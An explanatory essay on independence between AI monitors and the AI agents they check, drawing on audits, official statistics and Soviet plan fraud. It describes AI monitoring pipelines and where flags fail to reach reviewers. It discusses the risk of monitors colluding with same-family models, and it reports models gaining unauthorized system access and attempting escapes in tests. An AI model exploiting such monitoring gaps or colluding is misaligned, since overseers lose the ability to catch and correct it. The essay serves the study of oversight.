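# Independence between AI monitors and the AI systems they monitor

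## What does it mean for a measurer to be independent?

An AI monitor is an AI model that reviews what another AI system has done and flags problems. Some companies that build the most capable AI systems now use monitors to watch those systems at work, and people review what the monitors flag. A monitor is independent to the extent that it is separate from the system it checks. Separation matters because a checker that shares the interests, or just the misconceptions, of the party it checks may approve bad work. Statistical agencies, auditors and examination boards faced this problem long before AI companies did, and the terms are easier to learn from a case without computers.

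Suppose a school grades its own pupils' final exams, and the ministry of education ranks schools by their average grade. The average grade is a metric, a number that stands in for something harder to observe, here how much the pupils have learned. The school is the optimizer because the ministry judges it by the metric and it tries to raise the number. The measurer is whoever produces the metric, so the school is both optimizer and measurer when its own teachers grade the exams. Ground truth is the fact that the metric should track, established by means the optimizer does not influence. The ministry might establish it by sending an outside examiner to the school with new questions.

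Teachers can drill their pupils on old exam papers, or they can mark generously. Either will raise the average score faster than it improves the pupils' understanding. An outside examiner prevents the generous marking but not the drilling, because drilled pupils do answer the questions correctly. So independence protects the honesty of a measurement, but it doesn't fix a poorly chosen metric.

Both tricks are instances of Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart stated about monetary policy in the 1970s. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original wording, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026), an article from TDWI,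 a training organisation for data professionals, gives the example of a call centre that judges its staff by average call length, which leads them to rush customers off the phone. The staff don't have to falsify anything, because the calls really are shorter. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, lists other stand-ins, or proxies, that people try to improve: test scores for education, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research.

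### The dispute over proxies

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), described how proxies of this sort could lead to catastrophe. *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the observation that trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure quickly, and badly for the rest. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through enormous numbers of possible strategies. A police force could use it to reduce the number of complaints, but its success at preventing crime is much harder to measure. People would steer such systems with proxies, and for a time they would notice when a proxy went wrong and fix it. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning, people would leave them to more trial and error, and the proxies would diverge from what people want. The police in his example would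 end up creating a false sense of security, partly by hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano is describing what he thinks failure would look like if nobody solves the alignment problem.

The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence. Christiano also considers the obvious remedy, which is to monitor them, and calls such defences "immune systems". A defence works only while it has some advantage in understanding over the systems it guards against. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the defence must be automatic, and if machine learning produces it, it is subject to the same pressures to seek influence.

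Critics object that governments and companies have pushed hard on metrics for generations, yet many of those metrics kept tracking real welfare. This is a serious objection, because if pressure alone were enough to make a metric stop tracking welfare, these metrics should have failed long ago. A possible reply is that many of them were measured by people who were independent of those being judged. Where that independence was missing, as when Soviet enterprises reported on their own fulfilment of the plan, the numbers became unreliable. AI systems that check one another may also lack this independence.

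The strength of the reply depends on why the historical metrics lasted. If they lasted because separate measurers protected them, AI developers could try to copy the arrangement. If they lasted because human optimizers were slow and clumsy, a much stronger optimizer might distort them no matter who does the measuring, and separation would help less than it seems to. And if ordinary people could see when a number was absurd, the professional measurers may deserve only part of the credit.

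### Three kinds of independence

People who call a measurer independent may mean any of three things. Organisational independence means that the measurer has a different employer, management and source of funding from the optimizer. Incentive independence means that the measurer gains nothing, and furthers no goal of its own, when the optimizer's score is high. Statistical independence means that the measurer is no more likely to err on the cases where the optimizer errs than on other cases. The three often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can hold without the others.

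An examiner whom the ministry employs, manages and pays is organisationally independent of the school. But suppose she thinks its pupils have been treated unfairly in life and wants as many of them as possible to reach university. She then has her own reason to want a high average. If she acts on it by marking wrong answers as correct, her errors also occur exactly where the pupils' errors do, and she is independent of the school only organisationally.

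Suppose another teacher at the school retires next month on a fixed pension and does not care about the ranking. She has incentive independence but not organisational independence. If she has used the same textbook as her colleagues for thirty years, she will also miss the same errors as they do.

As an example of statistical independence on its own, suppose the school marks a multiple-choice exam with its own scanner, and the clerk who runs the scanner gets a bonus when the average rises. The clerk could cheat but hasn't. The scanner misreads faint pencil marks, which are as common on right answers as on wrong ones, so its errors are unrelated to the pupils' errors. A test of the scanner would find nothing wrong, but it would provide little evidence about next year, when the clerk may decide to cheat for the bonus.

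An examiner can have organisational and incentive independence and still lack statistical independence. If she learned physics from the same faulty textbook as the teachers, she will mark the wrong answer correct in good faith. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that the same problem arises when AI models write software and AI models check it. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software, recognises technical, managerial and financial independence between a developer and a verifier. Ghanem argues that two organisations can have all three and still have the same blind spots, because they license the same AI model or train their own models on the same public data. Separate organisations used to be a proxy for separate errors, though an imperfect one even among people. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs for one specification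 failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem labels it a hypothesis that AI models that build, defend and test software fail together to the same or a greater degree, since nobody has yet measured this across all three roles at once.

In Ghanem's account, independence is a relation between a checker and what it checks. An examiner may be independent of one school but not of another where she trained half the staff. A checker can also lose its independence during the work, as when a person reads a machine's verdict before forming a view and so is no longer independent of that machine.

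### Blind spots, collusion and bad measurers

The examiner with the faulty textbook and the examiner with a soft spot for the pupils may hand in identical mark sheets. The first examiner's errors come from a shared blind spot, a kind of case that both optimizer and measurer unintentionally get wrong. The sympathetic examiner is colluding if she knows that an answer is wrong and marks it correct anyway, because she is knowingly giving a false or softened report that benefits the optimizer. Collusion in this sense doesn't require an agreement or any contact, so the school may not know that she is doing it.

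The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Taking the school's name off the exam scripts makes collusion harder, but the examiner may still share the pupils' errors if they all learned from the same textbook. Hiring an examiner who studied from another book addresses that problem, but the new examiner may feel just as sorry for the pupils.

A measurer can be free of both faults and still be bad at the job. An examiner who marks every answer by tossing a coin is independent of the school in all three senses, but her marks are useless. Ghanem cites an experiment in which AI models judged whether code contained security flaws. Trivial renaming inside the code flipped the answer of GPT-4, a model from 2023, in roughly one case in six. A checker that fragile gives little assurance, even if it shares no blind spots with the system it checks.

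A measurer can also be accurate without being independent. In an invented example, a crude monitor misses half of all flaws, whoever made them, while a sharp monitor misses 10 per cent of the flaws made by one particular AI system and 2 per cent of all others. The sharp monitor is not statistically independent of that system, because it is five times as likely to miss the system's flaws as anyone else's. It is still much the better monitor, since even on that system's work it misses far fewer flaws than the crude one. But if its owner tests it only on flaws from other sources, they will measure a miss rate of 2 per cent and wrongly rely on that figure when monitoring the system.

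### How one AI model checks another

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of text. Many current language models are reasoning models, which can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond, as described in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI's safety document about one such model. A monitor with access to that text can see some of how a system arrived at an action. An agent is a language model with access to software tools, so that it can run commands, edit files or send messages through a long series of steps. A monitor looks for problems in what an AI system did, while a judge scores or ranks outputs, for instance by deciding which of two answers is better. A panel is a group of judges whose votes are combined. A model family, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a group of models that come from one developer or descend from one base model.

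AI companies use agents for internal work, including safety research and training new models, and they worry that an agent with aims its developer did not intend might sabotage that work. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, describes the usual precaution, which is called offline monitoring because it happens after the agent has acted. A separate model reads transcripts of what the agents did, and people examine whatever it flags and decide how to respond. As far as GovAI is aware, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published information about how they do this.

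Anthropic described its arrangement in April 2026, in a risk report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model of the same family. In outline:

1. An agent does a piece of work and leaves a transcript, which includes its chain of thought.
2. One Opus 4.6 monitor reads only what the agent wrote. It covers all the outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent set-ups, and a 5 per cent sample of other such outputs that show signs of tool use.
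3. Another Opus 4.6 monitor reads the agent's inputs as well. It takes a quarter of the exchanges in which agents in the common set-ups used a tool to act, much thinner samples of other traffic, and everything that the output-only monitor flagged.
4. An automatic filter throws out common kinds of false alarm, and a summarizing tool brings the most worrying actions to the top. For the monitor that reads inputs, the filter removes 95 per cent of the flags.
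5. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and escalate the serious ones, after which staff decide how much effort to put into an investigation.

The researchers at the end of the pipeline see only what its filters let through. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both incidents, but the pipeline did not pass them on to the researchers, probably because the filter is geared towards more serious dangers.

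Monitoring changed quickly over the following summer. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, OpenAI described a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action, whereas many older controls look at single steps. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The user set the task and presumably wants it finished, so the incentive independence of this human check is doubtful. According to a security commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic still runs two offline monitors, with Opus 4.6 reading every extended-reasoning output from common agent set-ups.

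At the end of August, after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It had also built an automatic classifier for its test environments that catches attempts to escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also admitted that human reviewers, who act as a second measurer after the monitor, had sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer.

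Outsiders can judge little of this from what the companies publish. Both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often a monitor flags these transcripts but not how often they pass the later filters and reach a person. Anthropic's April report includes one very small test of this, in which the filters passed on four of five planted transcripts. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had flagged independently, but employees may catch only the obvious cases, and then their agreement with the monitor is weak evidence that it catches the rest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing outside evaluators inside the companies to check coverage, reliability and escalation.

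Anthropic's April pipeline has no organisational independence, since the company owns the agent and the monitors and employs the reviewers. Incentive independence is harder to assess. A monitor has no salary to protect, but it could cover for a model whose aims it shared. Anthropic raises this possibility because it used Claude models as graders, monitors and scorers throughout the training and evaluation of Mythos Preview, though it considers collusion unlikely. In settings such as the monitoring of training, staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they picked by random sampling, text searches or other methods that don't depend on a model's score. They did not find many important misses. Such reading can expose a blind spot the models share as readily as it exposes collusion, provided the human readers can recognise the problem when they see it. But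 it is a modest amount of reading, and it leaves statistical independence largely unsettled. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from the same family, and how often they miss the same things has to be measured.

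## Why did some heavily rewarded metrics stay honest?

Governments win or lose elections partly on unemployment and inflation. In many countries, pensions and interest payments rise with the price index, so understating inflation can also save a government a lot of money. Yet central banks and investors in most rich democracies rely on these figures. The figures may have stayed honest partly because rules limit governments' influence over the people who produce them.

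### How a statistics office resists pressure

A finance minister might want inflation to look low before an election. Here the minister is the optimizer, and the national statistics office is the measurer. The minister's simplest option would be to order a statistician to lower the reported figure by a percentage point. If the statistician works for a separate office with its own management, the minister can't promote her for agreeing or dismiss her for refusing.

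The minister could instead replace the head of the office with someone more obliging. A fixed term makes this harder, particularly if it runs past the next election and the law allows dismissal only for misconduct. In the United States, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term and needs the Senate's approval (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Agency*, 2026).

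The minister could instead leave everyone in place and press for a change of method, such as dropping a product whose price has jumped. If the office publishes its methods, outside economists will see the change and can estimate what the old method would have given. The minister also cannot easily delay a bad figure until after the vote if the office announces its release dates months ahead, because journalists and traders will be waiting for it.

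The raw data is also protected. The office's price collectors visit many shops, and the shopkeepers have nothing to gain from a low national inflation rate. The minister would have to corrupt many collectors or shopkeepers to change the average. This protection may matter most, because the others help little if the numbers are already false when they reach the office.

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) contain general versions of several of these rules. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, European statisticians first adopted the principles in 1991, when formerly communist countries were rebuilding their statistics offices. Agencies are to choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations", explain their sources and methods, and make their figures available impartially. They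 may comment publicly when someone misuses a statistic. Another principle requires agencies to keep individual answers confidential and use them only for statistics. This protects accuracy as well as privacy, because a firm has less reason to lie about its payroll if nobody can use the answer to tax or punish it.

The principles are less specific than the protections in the example. They set no term of office for the head of an agency, require no release calendar and carry no penalty for a government that ignores them. The resolution leaves each country to guarantee the principles through its own laws and institutions.

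### School rolls and vaccination records

Many official numbers come from administrative records, which schools, clinics and other public bodies keep in the course of their work. A ministry of education can count pupils by adding up the rolls that schools send in. It can also use a household survey, in which interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask which children go to school. Schools may get more money when more children attend, but the interviewers do not.

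*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) compared official records with surveys in Africa. Its enrolment data covered 46 surveys in 21 countries. The average change in enrolment was 3.1 percentage points higher in the records than in the surveys, or about a third higher, according to the Center for Global Development's summary, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. Official figures overstated enrolment in 15 of the 21 countries, according to Quartz's *The infrastructure Africa really needs is better data reporting*. Sandefur and Glassman found no such bias outside Africa.

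The gap widened when school funding changed. When parents paid fees directly, a school gained little by reporting extra pupils to the capital. Several governments then abolished fees and gave schools a grant for each pupil, so every extra name on the roll brought in money. Sandefur and Glassman compared how much the gap changed in countries that made the switch with how much it changed elsewhere over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. The gap was 2.4 percentage points before the switch and grew by roughly 10 points after it. In Kenya, the Center for Global Development reports, official records show enrolment jumping in 2003, while two household surveys show it staying flat.

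Some of this widening could be innocent. Free schooling may attract children who enrol and soon stop coming, and a head teacher may forget to take them off the roll. But a school that earns a grant for each name has little reason to correct its roll, so even honest overcounts would tend to persist.

Vaccination is a weaker case. In 2000 Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, began offering governments a fixed payment for each additional child who received a full course of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi based the payments on the governments' own records. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared those records with surveys of the children's caregivers. In the countries that received this support, governments reported nearly 14 million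 immunised children, but the survey data supported only 7.4 million, according to HealthDay. Gavi may have paid $140 million more than the surveys justified.

The Center for Global Development replied at the time that people in the field already knew that surveys produce lower vaccination rates than clinic records do. The payments therefore can't explain the whole gap. Sandefur and Glassman later tried to isolate the payments' effect, and estimated that they led 41 African countries to overstate coverage by 5 per cent. Even that estimate may be too high, because in 71 more recent surveys, the records exceeded the survey estimates by about as much for other vaccines as for the one Gavi had rewarded, whether or not a country was eligible for Gavi's money. Careless counting probably explains most of the gap, and the payments at most a small part of it.

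Careless counting should produce errors in both directions, though, and these used to cancel out on average, but in recent decades they have not. The Center for Global Development found that governments' reported vaccination rates have increasingly exceeded estimates from the World Health Organization and UNICEF, with the largest change in the poorest countries.

Sandefur and Glassman think that governments misreported vaccination figures to foreign donors, whereas the people who ran schools misled their own government. An education ministry may therefore want the truth and employ honest statisticians, yet still publish a false number because it adds up what the schools send in. The UN's confidentiality rule would prevent this if it applied, since a count that determines a school's grant is not purely statistical.

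### Pollution audits in Gujarat

These comparisons show that separate measurers got different answers, but countries that abolish school fees may differ from others in many ways. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment on the question in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to its regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit and measure pollution three times a year. In principle they had good reason to be careful, because the board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. The board also barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

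The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued under the old rules. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work with a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically within about ten days of the audit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half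 received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors' readings with a separate measurement. The results for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, show how the auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

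| Factories | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had a randomly assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the particulate limit, while the back-checks put the share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' low readings fell in the same narrow band, and there were fewer very low readings in the audits than in the back-checks. The auditors seem to have preferred figures that were legal but not suspiciously low. Some of the low readings could have been genuine, if factories ran their filters harder on the day of a scheduled audit, but that wouldn't explain either pattern.

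Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some false reporting continued (see the 39 per cent in the table).

The new scheme seems to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than led more honest auditors to volunteer. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they had been assigned to the factory than when the factory had hired them. Comparing their reports with the back-checks pointed the same way, but there were fewer readings and the result was less certain.

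Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Honest reports changed factories' behaviour mainly when they made a severe penalty likely. This fits the record of the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than a tenth of cases where a factory was just over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

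The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone back-checks the work. If nobody checks, an assigned auditor can pocket the higher fee or take a bribe. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect, because reported pollution at the assigned factories jumped just when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

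The experiment shows that a separate employer is not enough to keep auditors honest. The auditors already worked for outside firms, which gave them a good deal of formal organisational independence. They lacked incentive independence, because the factory paid them and could hire someone else the next year. The new rules removed that incentive and added a reward for accuracy. Gujarat has since adopted part of the scheme. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software, introduced in March 2015, that assigns auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits which factory.

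### Argentina's price index

The measurer in Gujarat was weak from the start, but Argentina had a respected statistics institute, INDEC, until the government took control of it. Early in 2007 the government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and reported inflation soon fell well below private estimates. Low reported inflation made the government look good and saved it money, because the interest it paid on part of its debt depended on the official index.

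The economist Alberto Cavallo measured prices without relying on INDEC. For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he used programs to collect prices every day from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries, from October 2007 to March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, his index followed official inflation closely. In Argentina, it showed inflation of about 20 per cent a year, while the official rate was about 8 per cent. At those rates, prices would rise by roughly 89 per cent and 31 per cent respectively over three and a half years.

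The other four countries make the Argentine result much more convincing. A supermarket's website leaves out rent, transport and most services, so an index built from it could easily be wrong. But if those omissions fully explained the Argentine result, the online figures should have been badly wrong in the other countries too, and they were not.

Cavallo's index was independent of the government in all three senses. He did not work for the government, he gained nothing from a low figure, and there was no reason to expect his programs to make the same mistakes as INDEC. He took his data from public web pages, so the government could not stop the collection by dismissing an official.

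However, exposing the official figure as false did not fix it. The government fined private economists who published their own estimates, and opposition members of Congress then began publishing an average of those estimates under their own names. The International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina in 2013. The government introduced a new index the following year, but a full overhaul of INDEC began only after voters elected a different government in 2015. The second measurer took a few years at most to tell people that the official figure was false, but it had no power to correct that figure.

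### Night lights and reported growth

Most economic figures are harder to check than a supermarket price. Nobody can directly observe a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what it produces, and outsiders must usually take the government's word for much of it. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martinez used satellite records of the light each country gives off at night as a rough substitute. Light tends to increase as an economy grows, and a government that falsifies its accounts can't easily falsify the satellite images.

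Martinez compared how much extra GDP autocracies and democracies report for a given increase in light, because the lights are too crude to show any one country's true growth rate. If both were equally honest, they should on average report about the same increase, once other differences between them are taken into account. But autocracies reported more growth for the same increase in light. Martinez estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 2 per cent would report about 2.7 per cent.

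Martinez checked a long list of differences that could affect how light relates to output under autocratic rule, such as more dependence on oil or fewer people living in cities, and found that they did not account for the result. The exaggeration was also greater when a government had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth. It appeared in the parts of GDP that rest on the government's own information, but not in those that third parties can verify. This last pattern is hard to explain by differences in how economies use light, and it matches what happened to the school rolls in Africa.

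### Would the metrics have stayed honest anyway?

None of this proves that separation kept the good statistics honest. A government that lets its statisticians work undisturbed may never have intended to cheat, in which case independence would be more a sign of honesty than a cause of it. Martinez's comparison can't settle this, because democracies tend to have independent agencies, free newspapers, opposition parties and working courts together.

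Some metrics may have stayed honest partly because they were hard to fake. A head teacher can add pupils to a roll by writing down more names, whereas lowering a national price index means interfering with a system that draws on thousands of prices and many employees. But Argentina's government did lower its index, even though prices are about as visible as any economic fact can be. Difficulty seems to have affected how the cheating was done more than whether it happened. The government had to replace people in an established office to get the number it wanted, and outsiders noticed. A separate office can therefore help expose manipulation even when it fails to prevent it.

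A free press and attentive users may also have helped keep some metrics honest, but they were not enough in Argentina. Newspapers there printed the private estimates and shoppers knew what they were paying, yet the official index stayed false for years. They may still have limited the damage, because people who know that a number is false can stop relying on it. They are probably more useful for metrics that people can check for themselves. A shopper notices a 20 per cent rise in food prices, but nobody can tell by looking at a chimney whether the smoke contains 140 or 160 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre.

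Venezuela doesn't fit a simple version of the argument. Its government was known for interfering with public institutions, yet its official inflation rate agreed with Cavallo's supermarket data during the years he studied. A measurer without strong protection may still produce honest figures for a while, if those in power don't care enough to change them or expect to be caught doing so.

The Gujarat experiment provides the best evidence that separation itself has an effect. The researchers assigned the new rules randomly, so the two groups of factories had the same newspapers, courts and regulator, and their pollution was equally hard to see. Yet the factories under the new rules received far more truthful reports, so honest measurement does not merely reflect an honest society. The experiment does not show that separation works on its own, because the scheme also included back-checks and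 a bonus for accuracy. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

Some official statistics also seem to have stayed honest for decades, but only a second measurer can confirm this, and most metrics don't have one. Cavallo's programs and the household surveys exposed failures because they supplied a rival set of figures. Metrics that nobody has checked may be less reliable than the famous ones, so the known successes could make metrics look more reliable than they are.

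### The dismissal at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

The United States government recently broke one of the protections and left others in place. In early August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to NTD's *Trump Names Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Bureau of Labor Statistics* (2026). Such revisions are routine because some employers answer the survey late. President Trump accused the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of manipulating the numbers and fired her.

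Trump offered no evidence, Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in 2019, called the dismissal "groundless" and a dangerous precedent, according to Fortune (2025). McEntarfer had started her four-year term only the year before, so the fixed term did not protect her from a president who was willing to end it early.

It took about a year to install a successor. The White House first nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but withdrew the nomination in September 2025 after sharp criticism of his qualifications, according to Newsday. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015 but was on leave at the White House. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that at his Senate hearing in June, Matsumoto contradicted the president by saying he did not believe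 the bureau's data had been fabricated. Senator Alsobrooks's office (2026) complained that he would not say plainly whether price data contradicted the president's claim that the economy was booming. The Senate confirmed him in August, 51 to 47.

The protections below the commissioner are harder to remove. Career staff follow published methods to compile the jobs report from many employers' answers. Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist who now heads the Economic Policy Institute, argues in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that whistleblowers inside the bureau would reveal any meddling. That is plausible, since falsifying the figure would probably take several people, any of whom could expose it. But it is a prediction, and Argentina's experience suggests that a determined government can keep manipulating figures after its methods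 become known.

McEntarfer's dismissal may also affect the bureau even if no one falsifies a number. Any later commissioner knows that a weak jobs report can get them fired, which reduces incentive independence even though the bureau's legal position hasn't changed. Shierholz expects more lasting harm from the loss of public trust and from cuts to staff and funding. A bureau with fewer people may have to collect less data, which would make its figures less accurate even if the remaining staff are honest.

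## What went wrong with Soviet plan reports?

The American jobs report uses answers from employers who gain nothing when the national total is high. Soviet output figures came from the managers responsible for the output, whose pay and careers depended on those figures, and many of them lied. But the state also had statisticians, planners and party investigators who were supposed to catch them, so the lack of a separate measurer can't fully explain the false figures.

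### Plans, bonuses and pripiski

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set broad priorities for the economy. Planners turned these into output quotas, or plans, for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. Most industrial plans were measured in roubles at fixed prices, while plans for food and timber were measured by weight or volume. A manager's reputation depended on the ratio of output to plan.

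In *Forging Success*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2010) explains that a factory director lost his bonus, usually worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary, if monthly output was just 1 per cent below the plan. His management team shared in the bonuses, so they also wanted the factory to reach 100 per cent. Repeated failure could also damage a career.

A manager who was going to miss his plan target could add fictional output to his report. Russians called these additions pripiski, or "add-ons". They were a crime, because state plans had legal force.

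The state paid generously for exceeding the plan, but managers had little reason to claim much more than 100 per cent because a high figure could lead planners to raise the next quota. In the 16 cases where Harrison found the claimed percentage, the lowest was exactly 100 per cent and the median was 100.9. Gujarat's auditors had similarly tended to report readings just inside the legal limit.

### What the archives contain

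Until the Soviet archives opened, outsiders knew about pripiski mainly from censored newspapers and from emigrants. Harrison used two sets of archival records. The first came from a crackdown under a secret government decree against pripiski, issued in July 1946. Courts held 160 trials between that October and the following June, and justice ministries sent Moscow short summaries of 59 of them. The second set came from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members, who included most managers. Its files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 investigations of plan fraud, and the investigators considered 88 of them proven.

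The false output averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations, in cases where Harrison could compare the two. The average trial had about three defendants and the average investigation about five offenders. In the largest investigation, 76 officials shared guilty knowledge of the fraud. The average loss to the state was about 125,000 roubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the investigations. An average public employee then earned between 570 and 1,000 roubles a month.

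These averages probably exaggerate the size of a typical fraud. The two percentages come from only 10 trials and 29 investigations. The Russian republic summarised about a quarter of its 121 trials, and Harrison suspects that it picked the more serious or complex ones. In the late 1950s the control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year on all subjects and investigated about 1,000, and nobody knows how it chose which to investigate. In a later summary, *pripiski (plan fraud)* (Harrison, 2016), he describes the records as "selected as typical", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier doubts.

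The files also omit any frauds that nobody caught. Most of these were probably small, though some large ones may have gone undetected because the people involved hid them well. The files are therefore much better evidence of how managers cheated, and who helped them, than of how much Soviet output was fictional.

### Four ways to hide a shortfall

Harrison divides the frauds into four kinds, which differ mainly in who else had to keep quiet.

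Harrison uses the term "self-insurance" for a manager's practice of keeping hidden reserves for bad months. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan, investigated in 1958, grew part of its crop on undeclared land. The cotton was real, but the farm's yield per hectare looked higher than it was. Only people on the farm needed to know about the extra land. Harrison found just five cases of self-insurance, and all came to light because the manager was also breaking other rules and an insider reported him.

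Coinsurance meant borrowing output from the next month with the buyer's consent. In 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported on 31 August that it had met its August plan, but it did not meet it until 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's plan to complete. The provincial party secretary told the director to make this up by 5 October. The factory reported success on 2 October but finished on 15 October. Meanwhile, the factory won third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they had not earned the prize and began to grumble, which is probably how the scheme came to light.

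A manager who did not expect to make up the missing output could resort to fraud. In the last days of 1960, Chelyabinsk's city leaders accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished, although the buildings lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. The city administration had been using false reports to collect large illegal bonuses, including a million roubles that it shared out for 1959. The scandal became public because the residents were furious.

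The last kind is the joint venture, in which buyer and seller invented a sale together. In November 1960, collective farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine sold the state procurement office 2,000 tons of potatoes, which the farms were supposedly storing until spring. The office paid 340 roubles a ton, and a farm that failed to deliver had to buy its potatoes back at the retail price of 700 roubles a ton. In spring there were no potatoes, so the farms paid 1.4 million roubles for a crop they had sold for 680,000. On paper, the farms had met their potato plan, and the office had bought and resold 2,000 tons at the planned profit. But the farms had lost 720,000 roubles, and workers in eastern Ukraine never got the potatoes.

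### Why buyers and superiors joined in

The buyer should have been a natural check on the seller. In Harrison's example, an enterprise claims to have produced 100 tons of steel but delivers only 70. The buyer notices the missing 30 tons at once and may need them to meet its own plan. The buyer has better information than any inspector and a strong reason to complain.

But the buyer would also need steel the next month. If it reported the supplier, it might receive even less steel, or steel of worse quality. If it signed for all 100 tons, the supplier would owe it a favour and might deliver the rest later. Bad quality was also difficult to prove. These arrangements could break down if the supplier fell so far behind that it endangered the buyer's own plan. A joint venture removed that danger because the false sale fulfilled both plans.

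Buyers who knowingly signed for missing goods were colluding with the sellers whose deliveries they were supposed to measure. Buyers made up 12 per cent of the defendants in the trials Harrison studied and 8 per cent of the people accused in the party investigations.

The seller's superiors could also have intervened, but local party and government officials won promotion by showing that the enterprises below them had met their plans. An official who exposed a false report would have spoiled his own record too. This helps explain why the party secretary in Chelyabinsk quietly helped the tank factory catch up. The seller's superiors made up about a fifth of those accused in the party investigations, but only about one in twenty of the defendants in the trials.

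### The Riazan meat campaign

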